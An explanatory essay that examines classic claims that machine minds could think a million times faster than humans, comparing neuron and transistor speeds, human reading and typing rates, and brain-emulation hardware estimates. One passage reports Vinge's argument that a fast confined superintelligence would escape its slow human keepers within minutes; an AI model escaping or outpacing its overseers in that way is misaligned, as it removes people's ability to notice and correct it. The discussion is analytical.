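# Classic predictions that machines would think millions of times faster than humans

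## What the prediction says and which quantities it compares

Since the 1980s, some writers on the future of computing have predicted that machine minds would think much faster than human ones, in the boldest versions about a million times faster. The prediction compares the speed of transistors with the speed of neurons. A transistor, the tiny electronic switch in computer chips, can switch billions of times per second, while a neuron, the nerve cell that does the corresponding work in a brain, sends at most about a thousand pulses per second. If a machine went through the same steps as a human mind, and each step took a millionth of the time, it would reach the same thoughts in a millionth of the time. The language models of 2026, which match people at many intellectual tasks, do write faster than people, but by much smaller factors.

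A machine's speedup is the time a human needs for a given piece of thinking divided by the time the machine needs for the same piece. At a speedup of a million, a machine does a year of human thinking in about 31 seconds. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, rounds this to "an entire subjective year every thirty seconds".

| Speedup | Outside time for one year of thinking | Thinking that fits into one outside day |
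|---|---|---|
| 10 | 36.5 days | 10 days |
| 1,000 | 8 hours 46 minutes | 2.7 years |
| 10,000 | 53 minutes | 27 years |
| 1,000,000 | 31.5 seconds | 2,740 years |

A year here means 365 days of thought without sleep or breaks. A working year of 2,000 hours is less than a quarter of that, so at a speedup of a million it passes in about 7 seconds.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses the term "speed superintelligence" for a mind that does what a human mind can do, but much faster. *On the potential of superfast minds* (2024), a blog post, describes a brain emulation on fast hardware as the simplest example. A brain emulation is software that reproduces a particular brain in enough detail to behave as it does. At 10,000 times the speed of the original brain, it could read a book in a few seconds and write a PhD thesis in an afternoon. At a million times, it could do a thousand years of intellectual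 work in one working day. Simple arithmetic supports most of these figures. An ordinary reader needs a little over six hours for a book of 90,000 words, and six hours divided by 10,000 is about two seconds. Eight hours multiplied by a million is about 913 years. The post also says a dropped teacup would seem to take several hours to reach the carpet. That is somewhat too long, since a cup falls one metre in about 0.45 seconds, which would seem like an hour and a quarter to a mind running 10,000 times faster.

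The prediction mattered because, if it was right, research that now takes generations would take days, at least where it is limited by the speed of thinking. People would also have very little time to notice and correct what a fast mind was doing. During a one-hour committee meeting, a mind running a million times faster than a human's could do 114 years of human thinking.

### Neurons and transistors

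When a neuron receives enough signals from other neurons close together in time, it sends out a spike, a brief electrical pulse. The spike travels along the axon, a long fibre that leads to other neurons. At the end of the axon, it triggers a release of chemicals across a synapse, the small junction between two cells, and the receiving neuron turns the chemical signal back into an electrical one. In *Why Is the Human Brain So Efficient?* (Nautilus, 2018), the Stanford neurobiologist Liqun Luo estimates that the human brain has about 100 billion neurons and on the order of 100 trillion connections between them.

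A neuron's firing rate is the number of spikes it sends per second. Luo gives about 1,000 as the highest rate and about one millisecond as the duration of the fastest transmission across a synapse. Both figures lead him to a limit of roughly a thousand basic operations per second, performed one after another. He notes that some processes can take less than a millisecond, such as signalling between non-spiking neurons through direct electrical junctions and some events within the branches of a single cell. Most neurons fire far more slowly than 1,000 spikes per second, and writers who make the prediction usually take 100 or 200 as the rate of a fast neuron.

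Conduction speed is how fast a spike travels along an axon. The fastest axons are coated in myelin, a fatty insulating layer with regular gaps, and the spike jumps from gap to gap. *The Speed of Neurons* (2010) gives a common range of 10 to 120 metres per second for these axons. The top of that range matches the record in Discover's *Numbers*, 268 miles per hour (120 metres per second), for the neurons that run from the spinal cord to the muscles. The two sources disagree about axons without myelin. *The Speed of Neurons* gives 5 to 25 metres per second, while Discover gives about 1 mile per hour (less than half a metre per second) for some sensory receptors in the skin. Thickness may explain part of the difference, since thicker axons conduct faster. At 10 to 120 metres per second, a spike takes about 1 to 15 milliseconds to travel 15 centimetres, roughly the length of a human brain.

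A transistor passes or blocks an electric current depending on the voltage applied to it. Engineers join transistors into circuits that add, multiply and store numbers, and a regular timing signal keeps the circuits in step. The clock rate is the number of timing cycles per second, about one to several billion on today's processors. At three billion cycles per second, one cycle lasts a third of a nanosecond (a nanosecond is a billionth of a second). In that time, a signal passes through a chain of transistors, so each transistor switches faster than the clock rate suggests. Electrical signals in wires travel at more than half the speed of light, or over 150 million metres per second.

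The figure of a million comes from dividing one of these rates by another, and the result depends on the rates chosen. A clock rate of one billion divided by a firing rate of 1,000 is one million. Divided by a firing rate of 200, it is five million. Luo's Nautilus article gets 10 million by dividing 10 billion by 1,000. The 10 billion is the number of elementary arithmetic operations a personal computer can perform per second, which exceeds the clock rate because an ordinary processor performs several in each cycle. *Subjective Relativity, Time Dilation and Divergence* instead assumes that a machine with a brain-like design would need about a thousand clock cycles per thought. At a billion cycles per second, that gives a million thoughts per second, which is a speedup of a million if a human has about one such thought per second.

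### Serial speed, throughput and copies

A computer that performs 10 billion operations per second may perform them one after another or many at once. Serial speed is how fast one mind or model completes steps that must happen one after another. Throughput is the total work that all the parallel parts or copies do per second.

Adding typists to an office raises its throughput but does not speed up work that must be done in sequence. Suppose one typist works at 52 words per minute and is writing a 20-word sentence in which every word depends on the words before it. The sentence takes 23 seconds. A hundred typists at the same pace have a combined throughput of 5,200 words per minute, but the sentence still takes 23 seconds because none of them can start on the twentieth word until the nineteenth is settled. The extra typists help when the work divides into independent pieces, such as a hundred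 separate letters, which the office can finish in the time that one letter takes.

Running a thousand copies of an AI system gives a company up to a thousand times the throughput, but each copy keeps the same serial speed. FLOP/s (floating-point operations per second), the usual measure of computing power, also measures throughput. It counts all the additions and multiplications of numbers with a fractional part that a chip, or a building full of chips, performs each second, including those done in parallel. Latency is the delay between starting an operation and having its result. When each step needs the result of the one before, the chain takes at least the sum of the steps' latencies, however many other operations the hardware could perform in the meantime.

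By these definitions the brain has slow serial steps but very high throughput. Luo's example is a professional tennis player returning a serve of up to 160 miles per hour. The player has a few hundred milliseconds to follow the ball, move to the right spot and swing. At a millisecond per operation, that allows at most a few hundred operations in a row. The brain can do the task because it performs many operations in parallel. A mammalian neuron takes input from about 1,000 other neurons on average and sends output to about as many, whereas a transistor has only three terminals. Parallel work also improves precision. The signal of a single neuron may be off by one part in 100, but a cell that averages 100 neurons carrying the same information can reduce the error to about one part in 1,000.

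### Tokens and forward passes

A language model is a program trained on large quantities of text to predict how a text continues. It processes text in tokens, which average about three quarters of an English word. Short common words are usually one token each, and long or rare words take several. To produce text, the model runs the input through all of its layers, which are successive stages of arithmetic. One such run, called a forward pass, produces a probability for every token in the model's vocabulary. The software picks one token, adds it to the end of the text, and runs the next forward pass on the longer text. The model therefore cannot compute a new token until the previous one has been added. The layers within a pass also have to run in order, because each layer works on the results of the layer below it.

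A model can take in a long document much faster than it can write an answer of the same length, because all the input tokens exist before it starts and it can process them in parallel. The relevant measure of serial speed is output speed, the number of tokens per second that one user receives in one stream. A service that sends 50 tokens per second to each of 1,000 users has an output speed of 50 tokens per second and a total throughput of 50,000.

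### How fast people speak, read and type

Calculating how many times faster a machine is than a human requires a human rate in the same units. Observers can't count the words in a silent thought, so the practical baselines are speech, reading and typing, which researchers have timed.

Yuan, Liberman and Cieri analysed large collections of recorded telephone calls in *Towards an Integrated Understanding of Speaking Rate in Conversation* (2006). One collection held 2,438 English conversations whose transcripts another institute had matched to the recordings word by word. Dividing the total words of both speakers by the length of the calls gave an average of 196 words per minute, or 3.3 words per second, with individual conversations between 111 and 291 words per minute. The average rises to 236 words per minute if silences and noises are excluded, and falls to 164 if the words are divided by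 the summed length of all the speakers' turns, which overlap a good deal. Friends and relatives in another collection spoke slightly faster than strangers, at 214 words per minute against 193. The most suitable baseline is 196 because it includes pauses, and the time people spend searching for a word is part of the time that talking takes.

The best source on silent reading speed is Brysbaert (2019), *How many words do we read per minute?*, a review of 190 studies with 18,573 participants. Adults read English non-fiction at an average of 238 words per minute, or 4.0 words per second, and fiction at 260. Most adults read non-fiction at between 175 and 300 words per minute. Textbooks have long given a figure of 300, which Brysbaert considers too high. Some of the evidence for it came from tests that lasted under two minutes and used very easy sentences. Reading aloud is slower, at 183 words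 per minute. Brysbaert also reports that people read silently at about the maximum speed at which they can follow speech. He cites an earlier review of speed reading by Keith Rayner and colleagues, which found that people cannot read faster than 1,000 words per minute without a severe loss of understanding.

*Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes* (Dhakal, Feit and colleagues, 2018) measured the typing speed of 168,960 volunteers over the internet. Each volunteer read and memorised a sentence, then typed it as quickly and accurately as possible, for 15 sentences in total. The mean speed was 51.6 words per minute, or 0.86 words per second, with a standard deviation of 20 words per minute. The fastest tenth averaged about 90 words per minute, and a few people reached 120 or more. The volunteers may not be typical, because they were users of a typing-practice website, mostly young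 people who wanted to test or improve their typing. The mean is also too high for someone composing a text, since the volunteers only copied sentences. Finally, the paper follows the convention of counting any five characters as a word. With a more realistic six characters, including the space, the mean would be about 43 words per minute.

| Activity | Words per minute | Words per second | Equivalent in tokens per second | Source |
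|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conversational speech | 196 | 3.3 | 4.4 | Yuan and colleagues |
| Silent reading, non-fiction | 238 | 4.0 | 5.3 | Brysbaert |
| Typing (copying) | 51.6 | 0.86 | 1.1 | Dhakal and colleagues |

The token column assumes three quarters of a word per token. Speech and typing are rates of output, while reading is a rate of intake, and the choice among them can change a comparison by a factor of more than four. A machine that wrote 100 words per second in a single stream would be about 116 times as fast as the average typist, 30 times as fast as people in conversation and 25 times as fast as a silent reader.

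## The case for a million-fold speedup from faster components

Writers have compared the speeds of electronic components and nerve cells since at least 1950 and have drawn quite different conclusions.

### Versions of the comparison before 2008

*Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (Turing, 1950) introduced the imitation game, in which a computer tries to pass for a human in a typed conversation. In it, the mathematician Alan Turing estimated that the parts of the vacuum-tube computers of his day that correspond to nerve cells worked about a thousand times faster than the cells. He concluded that computers probably did not need to become any faster to play the game well, because this advantage gave them a "margin of safety" against losses of speed elsewhere. For example, a computer of 1950 carried out its instructions one at a time, while the cells of a brain all work at once. Turing expected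 the machine to use up some or all of its advantage, and he did not predict that it would think a thousand times faster than a person. The mathematician John von Neumann made a similar comparison later in the 1950s and was also cautious about what followed from it.

In *Engines of Creation* (1986), a book about nanotechnology, the engineer K. Eric Drexler argued from the speed of electronic components that a brain-like electronic device would work about a million times faster than a brain. He wrote that experimental electronic switches responded over a hundred million times faster than synapses, and that electronic signals travelled about a million times faster than nerve signals, which he put at under 100 metres per second. He used the smaller ratio because signal delays between parts limit how fast a device can run. He called the estimate crude, since a synapse is more complicated than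 a switch and changes its structure as a person learns.

To deal with this difficulty, Drexler proposed a design in which each synapse would be replaced by an electronic switch, with a tiny computer and a molecular machine that would rebuild the switch in response to activity. He expected the device to fit into less than a cubic centimetre. Because signals would travel shorter distances, it could run more than ten million times faster than a brain if engineers could keep it cool. His more cautious version was a block of sapphire the size of a coffee mug, which would run a million times faster than a brain and give off a million times as much heat. It would draw 15 megawatts and need three tons of cooling water per minute. Every ten seconds it would complete a year of a human engineer's design work. That is about right for an engineer who works eight hours a day all year, since a million times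 ten seconds is about 2,800 hours. The design depends on general-purpose machines that can build objects to order from molecules, and forty years later nobody has built one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later became one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, used machine speed differently in his essay *Staring into the Singularity* (1996). Papworth (2005), in *Eliezer S. Yudkowsky and Singularity*, quotes its opening lines, in which computing speed doubles every two years and AI systems then take over the research. From that point a doubling takes two years of the AI researchers' own time. The first takes two ordinary years. The next takes one, because the researchers now run twice as fast, and the one after that takes six months. The intervals add up to a finite total:

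2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years

Under these assumptions, the researchers reach a thousand times human speed about a day and a half before the four years end, and a million times human speed about two minutes before the end. The million-fold figure comes from compound growth and does not depend on the speed of neurons. The calculation assumes that an AI system thinks faster in exact proportion to the speed of its hardware.

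Eugene Leitl (1996), in *Re: extropians-digest V1 #110*, a reply on a mailing list for futurists, denied that computing power was doubling so regularly. He wrote that memory bandwidth, the rate at which a processor can fetch data, was hardly rising. A processor that spends its time waiting for data gains little from faster switches, so his objection applies to whether faster hardware would mean faster thinking as well as to the growth rate.

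The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the comparison to a wide readership in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). He compared the speed of light, 300 million metres per second, with the speed of signals in mammalian brains, about 100 metres per second, a ratio of three million to one. He also stressed that the brain makes up for its slow circuits by running roughly a hundred trillion connections at once. He expected machines to combine that parallelism with electronic speed.

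### Yudkowsky's calculation

The most careful statement of the physics is in a chapter that Yudkowsky (2008) wrote for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a volume of essays on dangers to humanity as a whole. The chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk*, compares the brain with physical limits and hardly mentions the computers of the time. Yudkowsky gives three figures:

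- The fastest neurons that anyone has observed fire 1,000 times per second.
- The fastest axons conduct signals at 150 metres per second. The speed of light is 300 million metres per second, and 300 million divided by 150 is two million.
- Each synaptic operation gives off about 15,000 attojoules of heat (an attojoule is a billionth of a billionth of a joule). Physics sets a minimum of about 0.003 attojoules for erasing one bit of information at room temperature, and 15,000 divided by 0.003 is five million.

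He concludes from these that a brain a million times faster than a human one is physically possible. It could be built without making it smaller than a human brain, cooling it below room temperature, or using quantum computing or reversible computing, which avoids erasing information and so escapes the minimum. He calculates that a human mind running at that speed would do a thousand years of thinking in eight and a half hours (8.8 is more exact).

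Yudkowsky gives no machine figure to compare with the firing rate. A clock rate of one billion cycles per second would give a ratio of exactly one million, and processors in 2008 ran somewhat faster than that. His figure of a million is therefore a round number at or below all three ratios.

The energy figure matters because a faster brain with the same heat per operation would give off proportionally more heat. The human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, so a copy a million times faster would need 20 megawatts, close to what Drexler allowed for his sapphire block. Yudkowsky's comparison shows that the heat per operation could in principle fall by a factor of about a million. But if the faster brain used only 20 watts, each synaptic operation would have 0.015 attojoules available, enough to erase five bits. If imitating a synapse takes thousands of bit operations, the machine has to use far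 more power than a brain.

The advantage from faster signals also depends on the machine's size. At 150 metres per second, a nerve signal crosses 15 centimetres in a millisecond, while light crosses it in half a nanosecond. The two-million-fold advantage therefore holds for a machine about as large as a brain. In a machine that fills a building 100 metres long, light takes a third of a microsecond to cross, which is only about 3,000 times faster than a nerve signal crossing a brain.

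Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky uses fast components to argue that AI could improve itself suddenly. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The physicists added layers of graphite and uranium slowly, but once the pile was large enough to sustain a chain reaction, the reaction proceeded at the speed of nuclear interactions. Yudkowsky adds that these interactions, like transistors, are much faster than neurons.

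The reactor is a less favourable example than he suggests. Most neutrons in such a pile trigger the next fission within about a thousandth of a second, yet the reaction in Chicago took around two minutes to double. A small share of the neutrons, well under one in a hundred, emerge seconds or tens of seconds after a fission, and the pile could not sustain its reaction without them, so these slow neutrons set the pace. Delays in fetching data from memory could similarly limit a machine whose transistors switch in far less than a nanosecond.

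### Bostrom's calculation

Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the argument to its widest audience outside futurist circles. The book lists ten advantages of digital minds, five in hardware and five in software, and two of the hardware advantages concern speed. AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents* reproduces the passage with his permission.

Bostrom first compares the speed of the computing elements. Neurons have a peak rate of about 200 Hz, and a modern microprocessor runs at about 2 GHz, which is about ten million times faster.

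He then compares communication speeds. Axons carry signals at 120 metres per second or less, while processors can exchange optical signals at 300 million metres per second, a ratio of 2.5 million. *Superintelligence 5*, a summary of the chapter for an online reading group, rounds this to about two million, the same figure Yudkowsky calculated.

Bostrom uses signal speed to show how large a mind could be. Suppose that any two parts of a system must be able to exchange a signal and a reply within 10 milliseconds. In a biological brain, a signal travelling at 120 metres per second covers 0.6 metres in the 5 milliseconds available each way, so the brain can fill at most 0.11 cubic metres, about the volume of a ball 0.6 metres across. An electronic system could fill 6.1 × 10¹⁷ cubic metres, the volume of a dwarf planet. Designers can use fast signals to make a mind bigger or quicker, and a machine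 as large as a dwarf planet would take as long to pass messages around as a large animal's brain.

| Work | Brain | Machine | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turing, 1950 | nerve cells | computer parts of 1950 | about 1,000 |
| Drexler, 1986 | signals under 100 m/s | electronic signals | about 1 million |
| Kurzweil, 2005 | signals at 100 m/s | light | 3 million |
| Yudkowsky, 2008 | signals at 150 m/s | light | 2 million |
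| Bostrom, 2014 | signals at 120 m/s | light | 2.5 million |
| Bostrom, 2014 | 200 Hz peak firing rate | 2 GHz clock rate | 10 million |

The firing-rate ratio is less stable than the table suggests because it depends on using the peak rate. AI Impacts' *Neuron firing rates in humans* estimates that an average neuron in the human brain sends only 0.1 to 2 spikes per second. Recordings tend to miss neurons that rarely fire, so many published averages are too high by a factor of around ten. With the average rate, Bostrom's division would give a ratio between one billion and 20 billion. Nobody argues for a speedup of that size, and there is a good reason to prefer the peak: it shows how soon a neuron can respond again, which is the time that matters for a chain of steps. The average mostly shows how much of the time neurons are silent. Still, dividing one frequency by another does not measure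 the speed of thought until someone explains what counts as a step.

Bostrom writes that anything the brain does in under a second cannot use much more than a hundred operations in sequence, and perhaps only a few dozen. The brain therefore cannot quickly perform calculations that need a long sequence of steps, as many important algorithms do. A digital mind could combine the brain's skill at recognising patterns with fast sequential calculation. This would let it use methods that no person could carry out unaided in a lifetime, even if the rest of its thinking ran at human speed.

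### The argument in numbered steps

None of these works sets the argument out in full. Written out, it has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Electronic components switch and pass signals N times faster than the components of a brain.
2. Some arrangement of such components can do the same thinking as a human mind.
3. For any given piece of thinking, this arrangement needs no more steps in sequence than the brain does.
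4. The machine has enough components to do in parallel whatever the brain does in parallel, and it can supply them with data, power and cooling at full speed.
5. The machine therefore finishes the same piece of thinking N times sooner.

A short formula shows how much depends on the number of steps. Suppose the brain goes through n steps that last t seconds each, and the machine goes through k × n steps that last t/N seconds each. The human time is n × t, the machine time is k × n × t/N, and the speedup is

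speedup = N / k

If a machine's components are ten million times faster than the brain's, as in Bostrom's value for N, a machine that needs 1,000 steps for each step in the brain thinks 10,000 times faster than a human. If it needs ten million steps, it thinks at human speed. Time spent waiting for data slows it further.

Most of the argument in the classic predictions is about the speed of the components, which few people dispute. Even a critic who thinks the argument fails can accept that electronic signals are a million times faster than nerve signals.

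Turing's paper mainly defends the claim that a machine could do the same thinking, and it answers a series of objections. In *Technological Singularity*, the mathematician and science-fiction writer Vernor Vinge (1993) also treated that claim as open to dispute, and he named the philosopher John Searle and the physicist Roger Penrose as serious critics. He described an August 1992 workshop whose participants gave little support to the arguments against machine intelligence and generally agreed that minds can exist on nonbiological material. In their passages on speed, Yudkowsky and Bostrom assume the claim is true. Drexler avoids much of the difficulty because his machine copies the structure of a brain, so its designer does not have to understand how thinking works.

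Drexler also gives the best defence of the claim that the machine would go through about as many steps in sequence as the brain. His device has one fast switch for every synapse, and the switches work in parallel as synapses do. Yudkowsky's calculation, for a brain made of faster parts, relies on the same assumption, but he gives no design that would satisfy it. Bostrom's main example of a fast mind is a brain emulation. An emulation on ordinary processors has to calculate what each neuron does, which can take many instructions per neuron, and neither ratio in his passage can be used to work out how many.

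Vinge's account of the 1992 workshop shows how uncertain estimates of the brain's computing power were. A minority of participants thought the largest computers of the time were within a factor of a thousand of the human brain's power. Most accepted the roboticist Hans Moravec's estimate that computers were ten to forty years from matching it. Another minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than most people believe, in which case the hardware might have fallen short by a factor of ten billion. These estimates concern throughput, but the amount of calculation also limits serial speed. If a neuron does the work of thousands of switches, a machine needs either thousands of switches in parallel or thousands of steps in sequence.

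The requirement for enough components running at full speed gets the least attention. Drexler considered cooling, and Leitl's complaint about memory was an early warning about data. Vinge mentioned, as a far-fetched possibility, that people might build a human-equivalent mind on hardware weaker than a brain if they accepted that it would be "literally slow". Similarly, Bostrom writes that the brain's computing power still compared favourably with that of digital computers, and that the best supercomputers were only then reaching the range of plausible estimates for it. If a supercomputer of 2014 could just match a brain's throughput, an emulation that used the whole machine would have run at about human speed, even though its processors had a clock rate ten million times higher than a neuron's peak firing rate.

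### Physical possibility and forecast

Most of these passages are weaker than predictions that someone will soon build such machines, though readers often take them that way. Yudkowsky's sentence is about what is physically possible. He then asks the reader to suppose that an extremely fast mind comes into existence, but gives no date. Bostrom's definition of speed superintelligence contains no number, and his emulations at 10,000 and a million times human speed are illustrations. *Speed superintelligence*, an Effective Altruism Forum entry by Pablo, traces the definition to pages 53 and 54 of the book, and *On the potential of superfast minds* quotes both passages. In a note to them, Bostrom adds that a speedup of at least a million is physically possible, citing Yudkowsky's chapter, so the two fullest versions of the argument are not independent.

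Some of the same writers made forecasts, but about other things. Vinge wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. Kurzweil expected a computer to pass for human in conversation by 2029 and put the singularity, his term for a period of extremely rapid technological change, in 2045. By then, he wrote, the machine intelligence created in a year would be a billion times more powerful than all human intelligence in 2005. That figure measures total capacity, which could come from a huge number of machines each thinking at an ordinary speed. Drexler wrote about his device in the future tense, but it depended on a technology that did not exist.

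*Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, an online supplement to the 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, describes machine superintelligences as likely able to think at least 10,000 times faster than humans on existing computer hardware. That factor is a hundred times smaller than a million, but the claim is bolder in that it doesn't depend on future hardware.

Yudkowsky (2006), in a draft of his chapter, warned against a related mistake, which he called the Fallacy of the Giant Cheesecake. Someone observes that a superintelligence could bake cheesecakes the size of cities and concludes that the future will be full of them, without considering whether the superintelligence would want to bake them. Similarly, even if physics allows a mind a million times faster than a human's, it doesn't follow that machines will think that fast. That also depends on which designs engineers know how to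 build, what they cost, and whether buyers will pay for speed rather than for more copies or a more capable system. The modest speed of the language models of 2026 is evidence about these factors, but not about Yudkowsky's claim about physical limits, because nobody designed those models to reach the limits.

### Speed as a cautious assumption

Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) debated Vinge's ideas on the Extropians mailing list, a forum for futurists. Hanson criticised Yudkowsky's doubling argument from *Staring into the Singularity*. In September 1998, Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *Re: Singularity: The Moore's Law Argument* that the passage was meant to illustrate positive feedback and was not a technical argument. He conceded that the scenario was implausible, since nothing justified an endless series of doublings or the assumption that AI systems would have exactly human abilities.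 He called it a "pessimistic projection" because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and any gain in intelligence beyond speed.

He described the scenario as a "least-case argument". It begins with the question of whether the world would become unrecognisable to us after a million or a billion years of further progress. Most people say yes and object only to the change arriving soon. But a mind that thinks a million times faster than we do does a million years of thinking in one year, so anyone who accepts the distant change has to explain why it could not come quickly. The argument does not depend on a mind cleverer than a human one.

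Treating the million-fold speedup as a minimum is reasonable, but it assumes that speed is the easiest improvement to get. That seemed natural in 1998, when hardware was getting faster on a regular schedule and nobody could write a program with human abilities. By 2026, language models had matched people at many intellectual tasks but wrote only modestly faster than they do. For these systems, a million-fold speedup is a more demanding assumption than further gains in ability, so a sceptic no longer has reason to grant it as a minimum.

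Yudkowsky relied on others for the hardware. In the same message he wrote that he had only a good amateur's grasp of nanotechnology and that Drexler had assured him fast infrastructures exist. If Drexler worried about programming such fast computers, Yudkowsky would assure him in turn that programming them seemed more probable than nanotechnology. He also thought that, given computing power equal to a human brain's and a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project, he could produce an AI with transhuman scientific abilities within five years, and that the singularity would follow between one hour and one year later.

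Vinge used the same millionfold factor in his 1993 essay to argue that people could not keep a superintelligence locked up. He asked readers to imagine being confined to their homes, with limited access to outside data, by masters who thought a million times more slowly. He expected that they would find a way out within a few years of their own time. Three of those years would last about a minute and a half for the masters. He called this fast but otherwise human kind of mind "weak superhumanity" (Yudkowsky's chapter misquotes it as "weak superintelligence") and thought it would probably burn out within a few weeks of outside time. Three weeks at that speed is more than 57,000 years of experience.

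Vinge doubted that speed was the important part. He asked whether a dog's mind, running at very high speed for a thousand years of doggy living, would ever arrive at a human insight. He expected "strong superhumanity", a mind of a higher kind, to differ from a human mind as profoundly as a human mind differs from a dog's. He thought too much speculation about superintelligence had relied on the weak kind, a human-like mind that runs faster. Bostrom similarly distinguishes speed superintelligence from quality superintelligence, a mind that can do things humans cannot do in practice at all.

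The example of a sped-up dog is a weak objection to speeding up a human mind, since a thousand years of human thought did produce a great deal of insight, but it is a stronger objection to applying the million-fold figure to any machine with fast components. If a dog could never prove a theorem, its time on that task can't be compared with a human's, so running the dog faster gives no speedup.

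## The case that copied brains could run fast if given enough hardware

A copy of a human brain avoids the problem of the sped-up dog. If the copy behaves like the original, it can do whatever the person can do, so we can compare how long the machine and the person take to do the same thinking.

In *Whole Brain Emulation*, a technical report that grew out of a May 2007 workshop in Oxford, Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) worked out what such a copy would require. They define a simulation as reproducing some of a system's behaviour, while an emulation also reproduces the internal steps that cause it. An emulation can succeed even if it runs faster or slower than the original, and it does not have to match the original spike for spike. Noise in the brain would soon make the two diverge, but the copy would stay within the range of what the person might have thought under the same noise.

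As with Drexler's device, the builders could copy a brain without understanding how it thinks. They would need a list of its parts and connections from a detailed scan, and a rule for how each part changes from one moment to the next.

### Why the speedup has a clear meaning

The computer applies those rules again and again. In one common scheme it moves every neuron forward by a short timestep, delivers any spikes, and starts the next step. Sandberg and Bostrom give the cost of one second of brain activity as

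operations per simulated second = c₁ × N / dt + c₂ × F × N × p

Here N is the number of neurons, dt the timestep, F the average firing rate and p the number of synapses per neuron. The constants c₁ and c₂ are the amounts of computation needed to update one neuron and deliver one spike. With 100 billion neurons, a timestep of 0.1 milliseconds, one spike per second and 10,000 synapses per neuron, simulating one second of activity takes 10¹⁵ updates and 10¹⁵ deliveries. The updates probably take more computation, since delivering a spike is simpler.

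This total, W, depends on the brain and on the detail of the model. A machine that completes H useful operations per second runs the copy at H / W times human speed. If W is 10¹⁸, a machine needs 10¹⁸ useful operations per second to run the copy at human speed and 10²¹ to run it a thousand times faster. H excludes operations that a processor could have performed while it waited for data.

All this assumes what Sandberg and Bostrom call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, small-scale events in a brain don't affect what happens on larger scales. A computer has this property, because a programmer can ignore the electric currents and treat the machine as a store of ones and zeros. Turbulent water lacks it, and if the brain does too, it cannot be emulated at any speed.

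### The hardware needed at each level of detail

Sandberg and Bostrom list eleven levels of detail, from large functional modules down to quantum interactions between molecules. The table gives some of their estimates for a human brain. The last column divides 10²¹ by the requirement for running in real time, meaning one simulated second per second of clock time.

| What the model tracks | FLOP/s for real time | Memory, terabytes | Speed on a machine of 10²¹ FLOP/s |
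|---|---|---|---|
| Average activity of groups of neurons | 10¹⁵ | 50 | 1,000,000 times human |
| Spikes of single neurons and the state of each synapse | 10¹⁸ | 8,000 | 1,000 times human |
| Voltages, ion channels and currents in each part of a cell | 10²² | 10,000 | 10 times slower than human |
| The above, plus small molecules such as neurotransmitters | 10²⁵ | 1 million | 10,000 times slower |
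| The above, plus proteins and gene activity | 10²⁶ | 10 million | 100,000 times slower |

In an informal poll, most workshop participants thought an emulation would need the level of detail in the second, third or fourth row. Two thought a coarser model might be enough, and two suspected that the first emulations would have to model the states and positions of protein complexes, which would take between 10²⁷ and 10³⁰ FLOP/s. Across the three rows that most participants chose, the hardware needed for a given speed varies by a factor of ten million.

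At the spiking level, a copy running at human speed needs 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. In 2022, Frontier, a supercomputer at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee, became the first machine to pass that mark on the standard benchmark, drawing about 21 megawatts. In theory, one Frontier could run one copy at human speed. Running it a thousand times faster would take a thousand Frontiers and about 21 gigawatts, the output of some twenty large nuclear reactors. The faster copy has the same synapses, so it still needs 8,000 terabytes of memory, and each machine would hold eight terabytes and 100 million neurons. The more detailed model in the third row would need ten thousand Frontiers just to run at human speed.

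The spiking estimate may be too low. It uses 10¹⁵ connections, 10 operations per connection at each timestep and 1,000 timesteps per second, which multiply to 10¹⁹ operations per second. Sandberg and Bostrom call their figures debatable and give them as orders of magnitude, but at 10¹⁹, matching human speed would take ten Frontier supercomputers and a thousandfold speedup would take ten thousand.

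A 2006 simulation gives a rough check on the third row. It modelled 22 million neurons and 11 billion synapses, dividing each neuron into six compartments and using equations for the currents through the cell membrane. Simulating one second of activity took 5,942 seconds on a supercomputer with a nominal capacity of 11.5 trillion FLOP/s. That comes to about 6 million operations per synapse for each simulated second. At that rate, a brain with 10¹⁵ synapses would need about 6 × 10²¹ operations per simulated second, close to the estimate of 10²².

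Sandberg and Bostrom also forecast when one million dollars would buy enough computing power to run a brain emulation in real time. For the spiking level, they projected 2019 from the growth in supercomputer power and 2042 from the growth in ordinary computer power. The 2019 forecast was wrong, since the Frontier supercomputer arrived three years later and cost hundreds of millions of dollars. They thought that human emulations should be possible before the middle of the century if the level of detail in the third row is sufficient.

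### Hanson on the price of speed

The economist Robin Hanson has argued since the 1990s that copied brains will arrive before anyone can write a program with human abilities, and that buyers will then choose how fast the copies run, as they choose any other product. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) assumed that a copy running at human speed would need 10¹⁵ instructions per second, a thousandth of the later spiking estimate. He described a copy living in a human-shaped body about 7 millimetres tall. Such a body is roughly 260 times shorter than a person and moves its limbs 260 times as quickly, so its mind must run faster by the same factor. Hanson calculated that the brain would draw about 16 watts if it ran on the molecular-scale mechanical computers that Drexler had designed, which nobody has built.

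He did not expect the first copies to run that fast. They would work with ordinary people and with machinery designed for human reaction times, so a much faster mind might not earn back the cost of its hardware. Higher speeds would become profitable once copies could work mostly with one another.

Hanson's later work relies on the rule that the price of running a copied brain is proportional to its speed. Suppose 100 million processors each simulate 1,000 neurons. If the owner doubles the number of processors, each one simulates 500 neurons and finishes a timestep in half the time, so the copy runs twice as fast. A given piece of thinking then costs the same, because the owner rents twice the hardware for half as long. In *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy of emulations ("ems"), Hanson expects this rule to hold from about a million times slower than a human to a million times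 faster.

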